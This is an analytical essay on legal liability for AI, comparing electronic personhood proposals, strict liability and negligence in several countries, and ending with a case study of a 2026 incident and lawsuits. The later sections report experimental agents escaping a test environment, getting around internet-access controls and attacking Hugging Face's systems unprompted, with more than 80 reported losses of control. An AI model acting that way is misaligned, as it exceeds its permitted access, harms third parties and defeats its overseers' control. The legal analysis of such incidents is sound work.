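Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher, compared a fund attached to something that acts for its owner to the Roman *peculium* in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). A Roman slave could not own property, but a master could set aside money or goods for the slave to trade with. People who made contracts with the slave could then sue the master for up to the value of that fund. This limited the master's risk and assured the other party that some money backed the deal. The comparison supports the case for a fund but not for personhood, because Roman law treated the slave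 as property and the defendant was always the master.

### The company as a precedent

Supporters of electronic personhood can point out that the law already treats things without minds as persons. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords held that a bootmaker's company was legally separate from him, even though he owned almost all its shares. In March 2017, a month after the European Parliament's vote, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. A robot's lack of feeling and understanding therefore does not rule out personhood. Legislatures grant legal personality because it is useful, and they can decide which rights and duties come with it.

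In 1992, the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether a computer could serve as a trustee and manage property for someone else. One objection was that a computer could not compensate the beneficiaries if it made a mistake. Solum replied that it could be insured, as human trustees often are.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, rejected the comparison with companies in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, an October 2016 study commissioned by the Legal Affairs Committee. She argued that a company can function as a person only because human beings act through it, while a robot is a machine with no will of its own. She also feared that electronic personhood would blur the line between people and things. When the committee voted three months after the study appeared, it still kept electronic personhood as an option.

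In early 2018 Nevejans learned that the Commission was preparing a strategy on AI and worried that it might include legal personality for robots. She decided to organise an open letter against what she called "this drift", modelled on one of Elon Musk's, according to her appeal for signatures on the website of SIDO (2018), a French technology fair. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) counts 156 signatories to the letter of 5 April, and UP' Magazine later counted 220. They included engineers, lawyers, doctors and ethicists. Euronews (2018) quotes them as saying that electronic personhood would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

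The signatories considered three models for a robot's legal status and rejected all of them. If the law modelled the robot on a human being, the robot would acquire human rights such as dignity and fair pay, which would conflict with people's own rights. If the law modelled it on a company, it would need human beings to represent and direct it. A trust, the common-law arrangement in which one person manages property for another, would also need a human trustee.

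The argument about human rights is the weakest of these, because a company can owe damages without having a right to dignity. Delvaux had invited this objection by writing of "specific rights", but the Parliament had removed those words a year before the letter. The argument about companies is stronger, since even the Whanganui River has human guardians who speak for it, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes.

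However, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows something close to a company with nobody behind it. A founder could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. The program would in effect own property and make contracts through the company. Other lawyers doubt that courts would tolerate this for long. If Bayern is right, the signatories were wrong that a legal person must have people behind it. But such a company would be a poor source of compensation, since nobody would have to add money to it when its own ran out.

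The letter also made a technical argument, which is weaker now than when it was written. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that the signatories accused the Parliament of having "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots were and how they learned. That was a fair criticism in 2018, when the most famous humanoid robot, Sophia, relied on scripts for much of its conversation. It would be harder to make now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers without anyone telling them to. The legal arguments have held up better because they do not depend on how capable the machines are.

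### Harm without a human at fault

The Parliament considered personhood out of concern that existing law might leave victims with nobody to sue. According to Recital AF of the resolution, the traditional rules "will not suffice" to identify who should pay if a robot can make autonomous decisions. On this view, an electronic person would be a defendant of last resort for accidents like the one with the cleaning robot, where every human involved had taken care.

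The recital overstates the problem. Two paragraphs earlier, the same resolution acknowledges that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. The gap exists only where liability depends on fault, or on a defect that the victim cannot prove. Under the French rule on things in a person's custody, for example, the custodian pays even if nobody discovers the cause. A legislature could fill the gap more simply by making an existing person strictly liable than by creating a new kind of person.

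A second attraction is that the victim would need to sue only one defendant. When a hospital's AI system misreads a scan, any of several companies may be at fault. A patient who could sue the system itself would not have to choose among them, and the companies could argue afterwards about how to divide the liability.

This would be a real benefit, but it does not require personhood. The European directive of 2024 already lets a patient claim the whole loss from one liable firm, and German traffic law lets an injured pedestrian claim from the vehicle's keeper alone. The Parliament's registration number would work just as well if it led the victim to an insurance policy, as a car's number plate does.

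A more limited kind of personhood avoids some of these objections. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose giving some AI systems just enough legal capacity for their decisions to count as wrongs, without letting them own anything. The firm that delegated the task would be liable for the system's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. This would remove the obstacle the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce saw to vicarious liability, that software cannot commit a wrong. The firm would pay the full damages, so no compensation fund would be needed.

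Teubner and Beckers make a serious proposal, and it differs from strict liability because the victim must show that the system performed badly. But a statute could achieve the same result in one sentence, by making a firm liable whenever its system does something that would be wrongful if an employee did it. Judges would still have to decide how well the system should have performed, and calling the system a partial legal person would not help them.

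### Who would fill the fund

An electronic person has no money until someone provides it. Under the Parliament's scheme, the contributors would be the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user, whom a victim might already sue under existing law. Delvaux's draft added that customers might pay a robot for its services and that the fund could keep the money. But the owner of a delivery robot would otherwise have received those fees, so the owner would still bear the cost. In the case of the cleaning robot, the infant's own parents might have contributed part of the infant's compensation.

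Making an AI system a legal person would change who pays for harm much less than the word "person" suggests, but it could reduce how much they pay. *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, accepts that a legislature could make a robot a legal person but argues that it should not, largely because people would use robots as liability shields. A firm would assign its riskiest work to a machine with a small fund, then tell the victims to sue the machine.

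One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an organisation with its own legal personality through which governments tried to support the price of tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, it owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that the states were not liable for the council's debts. The governments later paid part of the money in a settlement, though the courts had not required them to.

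The same thing can happen to an injured pedestrian. In the New York case *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a taxi ran over a man whose injuries cost far more than the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The taxi belonged to a company that owned two cabs and almost nothing else. Its main shareholder, William Carlton, had ten such companies. The court held that dividing a business in this way was not enough to make the shareholder personally liable. With electronic personhood, a fleet owner would not need to set up separate companies, because each robot would already be a separate debtor.

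Air Canada seemed to argue for a version of electronic personhood in *Moffatt*, without any statute to support it, and lost. A court in Hangzhou also declined to treat a chatbot that had promised a user compensation as a party that could bind itself.

Supporters can reply that a legislature could prevent abuse by requiring a large fund, or by keeping the owner and manufacturer liable as well. Delvaux's draft went some way towards this by limiting only claims for property damage. But if people and companies remain liable for whatever the fund cannot cover, the robot's personhood adds little, because the victim could have sued them anyway. Otherwise, personhood lets them leave part of the loss with the victim. Liability is also a weak incentive for a robot that cannot pay, as it is for any judgment-proof defendant.

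A common fund for all robots, another of the Parliament's options, would protect victims much better than a separate fund for each robot. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots and contributes €10,000 for each. If one robot causes a €3 million injury, its own fund would cover less than one per cent of the loss, while a common fund of €10 million would cover all of it. But a common fund makes legal personhood for each robot unnecessary, because the fund could pay the victim directly, as an insurer does.

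### Agents without an identifiable owner

All these replies depend on the victim being able to find a person or company to sue, and by 2026 this had become less certain. Anyone can download the weights of a capable model, run it as an agent on rented servers, and pay for them in cryptocurrency under a false name. If the agent earns enough to cover its bills, it could keep running after the person who started it has lost interest or died. Suppose it then tricks a retired teacher into sending it her savings. She may be able to see the money in a digital wallet but not find out whose wallet it is. Strict liability for deployers does not help her, because she cannot name the deployer. If the agent were a legal person, she could sue it and claim the contents of the wallet.

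The best argument for personhood today is that victims may have no one to sue when people run agents anonymously. Registration would do little to solve this, because people who hide their identity to run an agent would not enter it in a public register or pay into a fund for it. If a government could force them to register the agent, it could also make them give their own names, and the victim could then sue them as ordinary defendants.

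Courts can also reach property whose owner is unknown. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers had extorted bitcoin worth almost a million dollars from an insurance company's customer. The High Court in London froze the coins that investigators had traced, although nobody knew who the hackers were. This was practical because the coins were held at an exchange, which the court could order to cooperate. If only the agent has the key to its wallet, a judgment against the agent is no easier to enforce than one against its unknown owner.

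Ships are a closer precedent than companies. Under maritime law in many common-law countries, a person with a collision claim can sue the ship itself, have the court seize it in port, and receive a share of the price when the court sells it. The claimant does not have to find the owner, who may be hiding behind a chain of foreign companies. A legislature could create a similar action against an AI agent's wallet or computing account. The law would treat the agent as a defendant only for this purpose, without allowing it to own property or limiting anyone else's liability.

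If an AI agent has no assets, its victims can be compensated only from a fund that others pay into. European countries already have such funds for road accidents. EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A levy on AI developers or on the companies that rent out servers could pay for a similar fund for harm caused by AI. This would not require making the AI a legal person, just as the road-accident funds do not require making the vehicle one.

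The Law Commission for England and Wales was therefore right to make no recommendation on legal personality for AI in its 2025 discussion paper. It raised the idea as a possible, if radical, way to close liability gaps and noted many of the problems with it.

### How the idea lost support

The European Economic and Social Committee, through which employers, trade unions and other groups advise the EU's legislators, opposed any legal status for robots on 31 May 2017, less than four months after the Parliament's vote. It thought makers would become less careful if they could transfer their liability to the machine. It also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a human is always ultimately responsible for a company.

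The Commission had never shown much interest in electronic personhood. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, when the Parliament debated the resolution on 15 February 2017, the Commission's representative listed EU laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery and product safety. In the AI strategy that Nevejans had worried about, published on 25 April 2018, the Commission promised guidance on product liability and did not propose electronic personhood. The open letter had appeared less than three weeks earlier, so it is hard to say whether it had any effect.

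In *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), the Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, had also argued that only human beings are autonomous in the ethical sense and that nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine. This does not settle the legal question, because a company can owe money without being morally responsible for anything. Delvaux herself was by now undecided. She told Politico that April that she was not sure legal personality was a good idea, but wanted every option considered.

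The experts who advised the Commission on liability in 2019 gave more practical reasons against electronic personhood. They thought that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons have created. Where it cannot, they thought new duties for existing persons would work better than a new kind of person. An electronic person would need its own assets to pay damages, so a legislature would have to decide how such a person could acquire and manage them. Those assets would in effect cap what victims could recover. Victims would then try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine, much as creditors ask courts to ignore the separate personality of a company. Courts would have to decide when to allow this, and the law would be no simpler than before.

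The Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020, in the resolution that proposed strict liability for deployers of high-risk AI. In 2017 its members had worried that nobody might be identifiable as responsible. The 2020 resolution stated that harm caused by AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, and that legal personality was therefore unnecessary. The draft regulation attached to it opened by stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. In a separate resolution on intellectual property the same day, the Parliament also opposed personality for AI because it might discourage human creators.

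Delvaux was no longer a member of the Parliament elected in 2019, and Axel Voss, the centre-right German who later defended the AI Liability Directive, led the work on the 2020 resolution. But the reversal was smaller than the headlines of 2017 suggested. The earlier Parliament had asked for a study of electronic personhood "in the long run" and wanted a human to be responsible in the meantime. The new Parliament dropped the study but kept compulsory insurance and human responsibility.

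### American states that ban AI personhood

Some US state legislatures have gone further and prohibited legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, denying personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota changed its statutory definition of a person to similar effect in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and objects in space.

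As these lists suggest, AI was a secondary concern for the legislators, who were mostly reacting to campaigns for the legal rights of nature, and in Utah to a proposal to make the Great Salt Lake a legal person. No court in these states was about to hold a robot liable, but the laws rule out in advance the defence that a company's AI agent is a separate person who should pay the damages.

The bans are less effective against the kind of company Bayern describes. A limited liability company remains a legal person in all three states, and a ban on AI personhood does not obviously stop the company's founder from letting software make every decision. To prevent machines from serving as liability shields, legislators would need to regulate who may own and manage a company, and how much money or insurance it must have.

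The three laws also leave open who should pay when an AI system injures someone. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient, prohibit them from owning property or serving as company directors, and make owners or users responsible for the harm their systems cause. Developers would be liable for defects under ordinary product liability rules.

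## Whether the legal tradition decides the rule

With electronic personhood out of favour, the main choice is between strict liability and negligence. A country's legal tradition does not reliably predict which rule it will apply to AI. Lawyers often associate strict liability with civil-law countries and negligence with common-law countries, but there are too many exceptions on both sides. Some of the evidence does fit the association. In France, the custodian of a thing is liable for harm it causes even if nobody was careless, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects negligence to govern most claims about AI in England.

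### Strict liability made by common-law judges

English judges created a form of strict liability without any statute in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), 62 years before the *Jand'heur* ruling in France. John Rylands had hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. They found disused mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly, and water ran through the shafts into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, and people are generally not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. The judges still held him liable, because anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it there at their own risk.

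American judges did the same for defective products. In 1957 William Greenman was using a power tool his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out of it and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late to claim for breach of warranty. In *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California held that the delay did not matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if a defect in its product injures someone.

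The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, turned this into a general rule in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965. A restatement has no legal force of its own, but courts or legislatures in most states adopted the rule over the next two decades. A few states, including Massachusetts and Michigan, never did. Lawyers had been studying the American cases for twenty years by the time Europe's first product liability directive was adopted in 1985. Common-law judges therefore did much to shape the rule that the European Union has now extended to software.

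### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts also developed *Rylands* into the doctrine of abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous", activities. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that the doctrine should cover the most capable AI models. He cites developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no guardrail will be perfect. If they are right, some danger remains even when everyone is careful, as with dynamite. If the doctrine applied, the company hosting a model and the customer using it might each be liable for a victim's entire loss, and no jury would have to work out from cutting-edge research what a careful developer would have done.

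Courts in most states decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from section 520 of the same restatement. The table applies them to a company that tests an agent that can break into computers.

| Factor | Application to the test |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Probably met, given the number of break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 |
| Harm likely to be great | Uncertain: Porcaro calls the known theft of data in the OpenAI case fairly benign, but a hospital could be next |
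| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed |
| Not a matter of common usage | Probably met for testing a frontier model, but not for everyday use of agents |
| Unsuitable location | Hard to apply, since an agent with internet access can do harm anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Probably not met, because such tests also help to find and fix security flaws |

The reasonable-care factor often decides these cases. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the cleanup cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. The chemical had not corroded the tank, so somebody's carelessness had probably caused the leak, and negligence law could deal with that.

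This reasoning is awkward for Porcaro, who describes the OpenAI incident as a perfect example but also says that the company tested its model with few safeguards. OpenAI took almost a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. If better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the break-in, a court following Posner would have the victims sue in negligence. For strict liability to apply, they would need evidence that agents escape even from well-run tests.

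In the Washington state case *Siegler v Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of petrol came loose from its lorry, and a 17-year-old motorist died in the explosion. The court imposed strict liability partly because such an explosion tends to destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A lawyer could argue that an opaque AI system makes it similarly hard for a victim to prove what went wrong, although the developer's logs usually survive.

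Porcaro acknowledges another obstacle: the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm. A more recent restatement requires a "highly significant risk of physical harm", and most break-ins by AI agents have caused only loss of data or money. Porcaro thinks judges might stretch the doctrine, particularly if an attack on a computer system injures people, and suggests that state legislatures could also adopt it. Legislation seems much more likely to succeed for stolen data.

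### Britain's statutes on automated vehicles

In Britain, a cyclist hit by a human driver has to prove that the driver was careless. Parliament removed this requirement for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective either. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If a vehicle is legally exempt from insurance, as some public bodies' vehicles are, its owner pays.

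The exceptions mostly concern people who misuse the car, and an injured cyclist would still receive compensation. An insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened only because that person carelessly let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude an owner's own injuries if they result from forbidden software changes, or from failing to install an update the owner knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

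The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer's liability and adds a licensing system. Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. Prosecutors generally cannot charge the person in the driving seat with offences arising from how the vehicle drove itself.

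Britain, a common-law country, has adopted nearly the same rule for driverless cars as Germany, where the keeper pays through compulsory insurance. The British rule is more generous in one respect, because it sets no upper limit on compensation for injuries. But like the German statutes, it covers only the risk the legislature meant to address, so it does not help a patient harmed by software that misreads a scan.

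### Fault in the German code

Germany's Civil Code, in force since 1900, makes fault the default basis for liability. Under Section 823, people are liable only for harm they cause unlawfully and either intentionally or carelessly. The drafters shared the view of the jurist Rudolf von Jhering, who had written in 1867 that the duty to pay arises from fault and not from the damage.

The German code is less strict than English law in one common situation. If a roofing firm's employee carelessly drops a hammer on a passer-by, the firm is vicariously liable in England, but under section 831 of the German code it can escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. German judges have found ways around this rule because it is hard on victims, but it is still in the code.

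German fault liability has developed through precedent, much as negligence has. In 1903 the country's highest court held that a public authority could be liable to a pedestrian who slipped on icy steps, although the code does not mention a duty to grit them. Judges have since recognised duties of care for almost anyone who creates or controls a source of danger, including manufacturers. A German lawyer advising an AI developer about section 823 would therefore read cases, as an English lawyer would.

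### The Hangzhou ruling

China also has a civil code, and its first ruling on false information from a chatbot applied fault liability. In 2025 a man asked a chatbot about applying to a university. It described a campus that did not exist and repeated the claim when he objected, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. When he showed it proof, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

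The court dismissed the claim and announced on 29 December 2025 that its judgment had taken effect. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so the fullest English account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by two lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons.

The promise of compensation was the easiest issue. An AI system is not a person in Chinese law, so it could not make a binding promise. It was also not the developer's agent or messenger, and no evidence showed that the developer had programmed it to offer compensation. The court added that the user could not reasonably have relied on the promise, because generative AI works with probabilities and its output is uncertain.

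The court then had to choose between strict product liability and article 1165 of the Civil Code, the general rule on fault. It chose fault because it considered generative AI a service, not a product. According to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, the court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and that nobody can test it against a fixed standard of quality. The court also thought that the developer cannot properly foresee or control what the chatbot writes, that the content is not usually very dangerous, and that strict liability would burden developers unreasonably.

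The difficulty of defining a defect in a system with many uses is a better reason for sparing developers from liability than their lack of control over the system. Supporters of strict liability cite that same lack of control as a reason to hold developers liable.

To decide whether the developer was at fault, the court considered three duties:

- The developer must screen strictly for illegal and harmful content. It does not have to guarantee that everything else is accurate, which the court thought technically impossible for a general chatbot.
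- It must tell users prominently that the system makes mistakes, and give explicit warnings when a question concerns someone's safety or property.
- It must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry. Services for medicine, counselling or emotional companionship have to meet a higher standard.

The developer had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It had completed the security filings required by the government and showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault. It also found no harm, because the false information had not affected any decision the user made.

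In *Moffatt*, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. Both the common-law tribunal and the civil-law court asked whether the company had taken reasonable care, but the tribunal was tougher on the defendant because the facts were different. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares, which the airline could easily have checked, and the passenger had lost money.

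Chinese courts apply strict product liability to some AI. Dai and colleagues describe a case from the city of Huaihua in which a driver bought an electric car because of the seller's claims about its automatic emergency braking. The manual warned that the system could not replace a driver, but the court still held that the system fell short of the safety consumers could reasonably expect and was unreasonably dangerous. The Supreme People's Court has included the case in a database of reference cases for other judges.

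### The Supreme People's Court's provisions of 2026

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, they are a policy document that creates no new law. They set out how judges should apply existing law and have considerable authority in practice. The court could have issued a formal judicial interpretation instead. Such interpretations take longer to draft because they are meant to last, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026).

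Under article 3 of the official text, in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), judges must apply the general fault rule unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. They should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what its developer did or could have done to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. Article 2 adds that responsibility should reflect the differences between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones.

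The Civil Code expressly imposes strict liability for defective products, so Article 3 alone does not confirm the Hangzhou ruling. The outcome still depends on whether a chatbot is a product. The law professor Sun Haoliang answers this in *规则转译* (2026), an article in China's main legal newspaper, 法治日报. Sun reads the provisions as placing AI in physical form, such as a self-driving car, under product liability, and generative AI in principle under fault liability. On this reading, even risky uses of generative AI in medicine or finance only raise the standard of care. If Sun is right, the provisions confirm the ruling and extend it to cases far more serious than a wrong answer about a campus. The lawyers writing for CTILS had left open what should happen if false information led to a user's death.

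Developers can still lose under fault liability. Under article 7, if a chatbot defames someone or invades their privacy, the developer is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim complains. The victim does not have to supply a web address, as they would for an ordinary website, because the system produces the text afresh each time. 人民法院报's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an official account of the drafting, mentions another case in which a developer was liable because its system had invented a criminal offence. The senior judges who reviewed the draft also said that courts may hold a developer liable without a complaint if the violation is obvious.

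For cars, the provisions refer judges to existing traffic and product liability law. 刘 (2026), in *"临危甩锅"成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, describes the familiar problem of driver-assistance systems switching themselves off a second before a crash and leaving the driver responsible. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause the harm, the victim can now claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. A draft traffic law that went to the national legislature on 25 August would also make manufacturers responsible for traffic offences committed while a car is driving itself.

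According to Zhao, China's highest court chose fault as the default to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. China therefore starts from much the same position as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, for a reason unrelated to having a civil code.

### Who may create a new strict liability

Legal systems differ in who may introduce strict liability for a new risk. This matters for AI because accidents usually happen before legislatures address the risk, so the first victims depend on what judges are allowed to do.

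French judges have more freedom than their code suggests. Article 5 forbids them to lay down general rules when they decide cases, but they built the rule on liability for things in a person's custody from a single sentence of the code. They did something similar in 1991, when the Court of Cassation held an association liable after a man with a mental disability, who lived at its residential centre, set fire to the Blieck family's forest. The court relied on the same sentence, which also mentions persons for whom one is responsible. Later rulings established that such an association cannot escape liability by proving that it was careful. A French court that wanted to make the deployer of an AI agent strictly liable could start from that sentence.

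German judges leave it to the legislature to create new forms of strict liability. In August 1908 a storm tore one of Count Zeppelin's airships from its moorings near Stuttgart, and a spectator was hurt. A statute already made railways strictly liable, and an airship is hardly less dangerous than a train, but in 1912 the highest court refused to extend the statute by analogy. The legislature introduced strict liability for aircraft in 1922. German judges can, however, shift the burden of proof. After a contaminated vaccine killed more than 4,000 chickens, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1968 that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault.

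English judges now take a position close to the German one. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent spilled at a tannery seeped into the ground and contaminated a borehole more than a mile away. The water company spent almost £1 million on a new source and sued under *Rylands*. The House of Lords rejected the claim because nobody could have foreseen this kind of damage when the spills occurred. Lord Goff also declined to turn *Rylands* into a general rule for dangerous activities. He thought Parliament was better placed to create one, since a statute can define precisely which activities it covers. An English court is therefore unlikely to apply *Rylands* to an escaped AI agent. Australia's highest court went further in the same year and absorbed *Rylands* into negligence.

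American judges may still extend strict liability case by case without relying on a code article or statute, as they did for petrol lorries in *Siegler*. Each state's courts decide for themselves, so a Washington judge could treat testing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous while an Illinois judge refuses to.

France and the United States therefore resemble each other on this point more than either resembles the other main country in its own tradition. China is harder to place. Its Civil Code allows strict liability only where a statute provides for it, as in Germany, but article 1236 makes people liable for harm from "highly dangerous" activities. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether judges may apply this article to activities that the code does not name. The Hangzhou court thought that generating text was not normally a high-risk activity, but it would be harder to conclude this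 about an agent that attacks computers.

### Where tradition could still make a difference

Comparing Quebec with Ontario isolates the effect of legal tradition better than comparing whole countries, which also differ in health care, insurance and the size of their AI industries. Quebec has a civil code and Ontario follows the common law, but both have the same national government and largely the same AI companies. Under article 1465 of Quebec's code, the custodian of a thing must pay for harm caused by its "autonomous act" unless the custodian proves that it was not at fault. This wording fits AI well, although the drafters did not have AI in mind.

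Suppose a company runs identical delivery robots in Montreal and Toronto, and a robot in each city knocks down a pedestrian and nobody can explain why. In Montreal the company would probably have to prove that it had been careful, while in Toronto the pedestrian would have to prove that the company had been careless. If victims in Quebec won such cases more often than victims in Ontario, or settled them for more, that would be good evidence that the legal tradition matters. The evidence would be much weaker if Ontario judges inferred carelessness from the accident itself and the results were the same.

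Louisiana, the only American state whose private law rests on a civil code of French descent, shows that such an effect may not last. In *Loescher v Parr* (1975), a tree with a rotten core fell on a neighbour's car. The tree's owner had no reason to know that it was diseased, but the Supreme Court of Louisiana held him strictly liable under an article of the code modelled on the French rule about things in a person's custody. In 1996 the state legislature changed the code so that a victim must generally prove that the custodian knew or should have known of the defect.

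## One incident under four legal systems

The cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a more direct comparison between countries. Experimental OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The attack injured nobody, the victim was a business, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. Two lawsuits over the attack are pending in California, but neither asks for damages. This section therefore compares what a victim could recover there with what it could recover on the same facts in England, Germany and France.

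### What OpenAI admits

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI concedes much of what a claimant would have to prove. It accepts that its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI sells, and no human directed them. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a security problem on 5 July did not understand how badly the isolation had failed, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

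The damage seems to have been limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agents sent destructive commands to its cloud systems only as simulations. Most of their 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face's losses are therefore probably mainly financial, such as the cost of investigating the attack, securing its systems and replacing any customers who left.

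The parties will probably disagree about what OpenAI knew and when. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of the problem from Hugging Face, days after the attack. But in its August account, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which led its staff to connect the agents to the attack the next day.

### The two lawsuits

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). He asked OpenAI to commit $100 million and to publish the agents' records so that researchers could study them (The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*).

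Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It accuses the company of violating California's hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. But LASST's own computers were not the target, so it brought the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

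A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, to meet this requirement, LASST relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. This may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association rely on staff time it had diverted to oppose an insurer's policy.

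LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and withheld information from investigators. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI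 tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first claim could hurt OpenAI in court, because if every lab knows that agents may escape, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen its own agents doing so. Common practice can be evidence of reasonable care, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can still find that a whole industry has been careless.

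The nuisance claim is arguable. A typical public nuisance blocks a road or pollutes a river, while the agents broke into private computers. But in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for public nuisance for promoting lead paint they knew to be dangerous, even though the paint was inside private homes. Bonta would have to persuade a judge that the public has a shared right to be safe from AI experiments that escape onto the internet.

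The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. The penalties could be far larger if the court instead counted misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting misleading communications about pelvic mesh.

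California is using general laws partly because its AI statute covers so little. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, developers must report only "critical safety incidents", such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to return money or property it obtained improperly. None of this is designed to compensate Hugging Face for the cost of dealing with the attack.

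### A claim for damages in California

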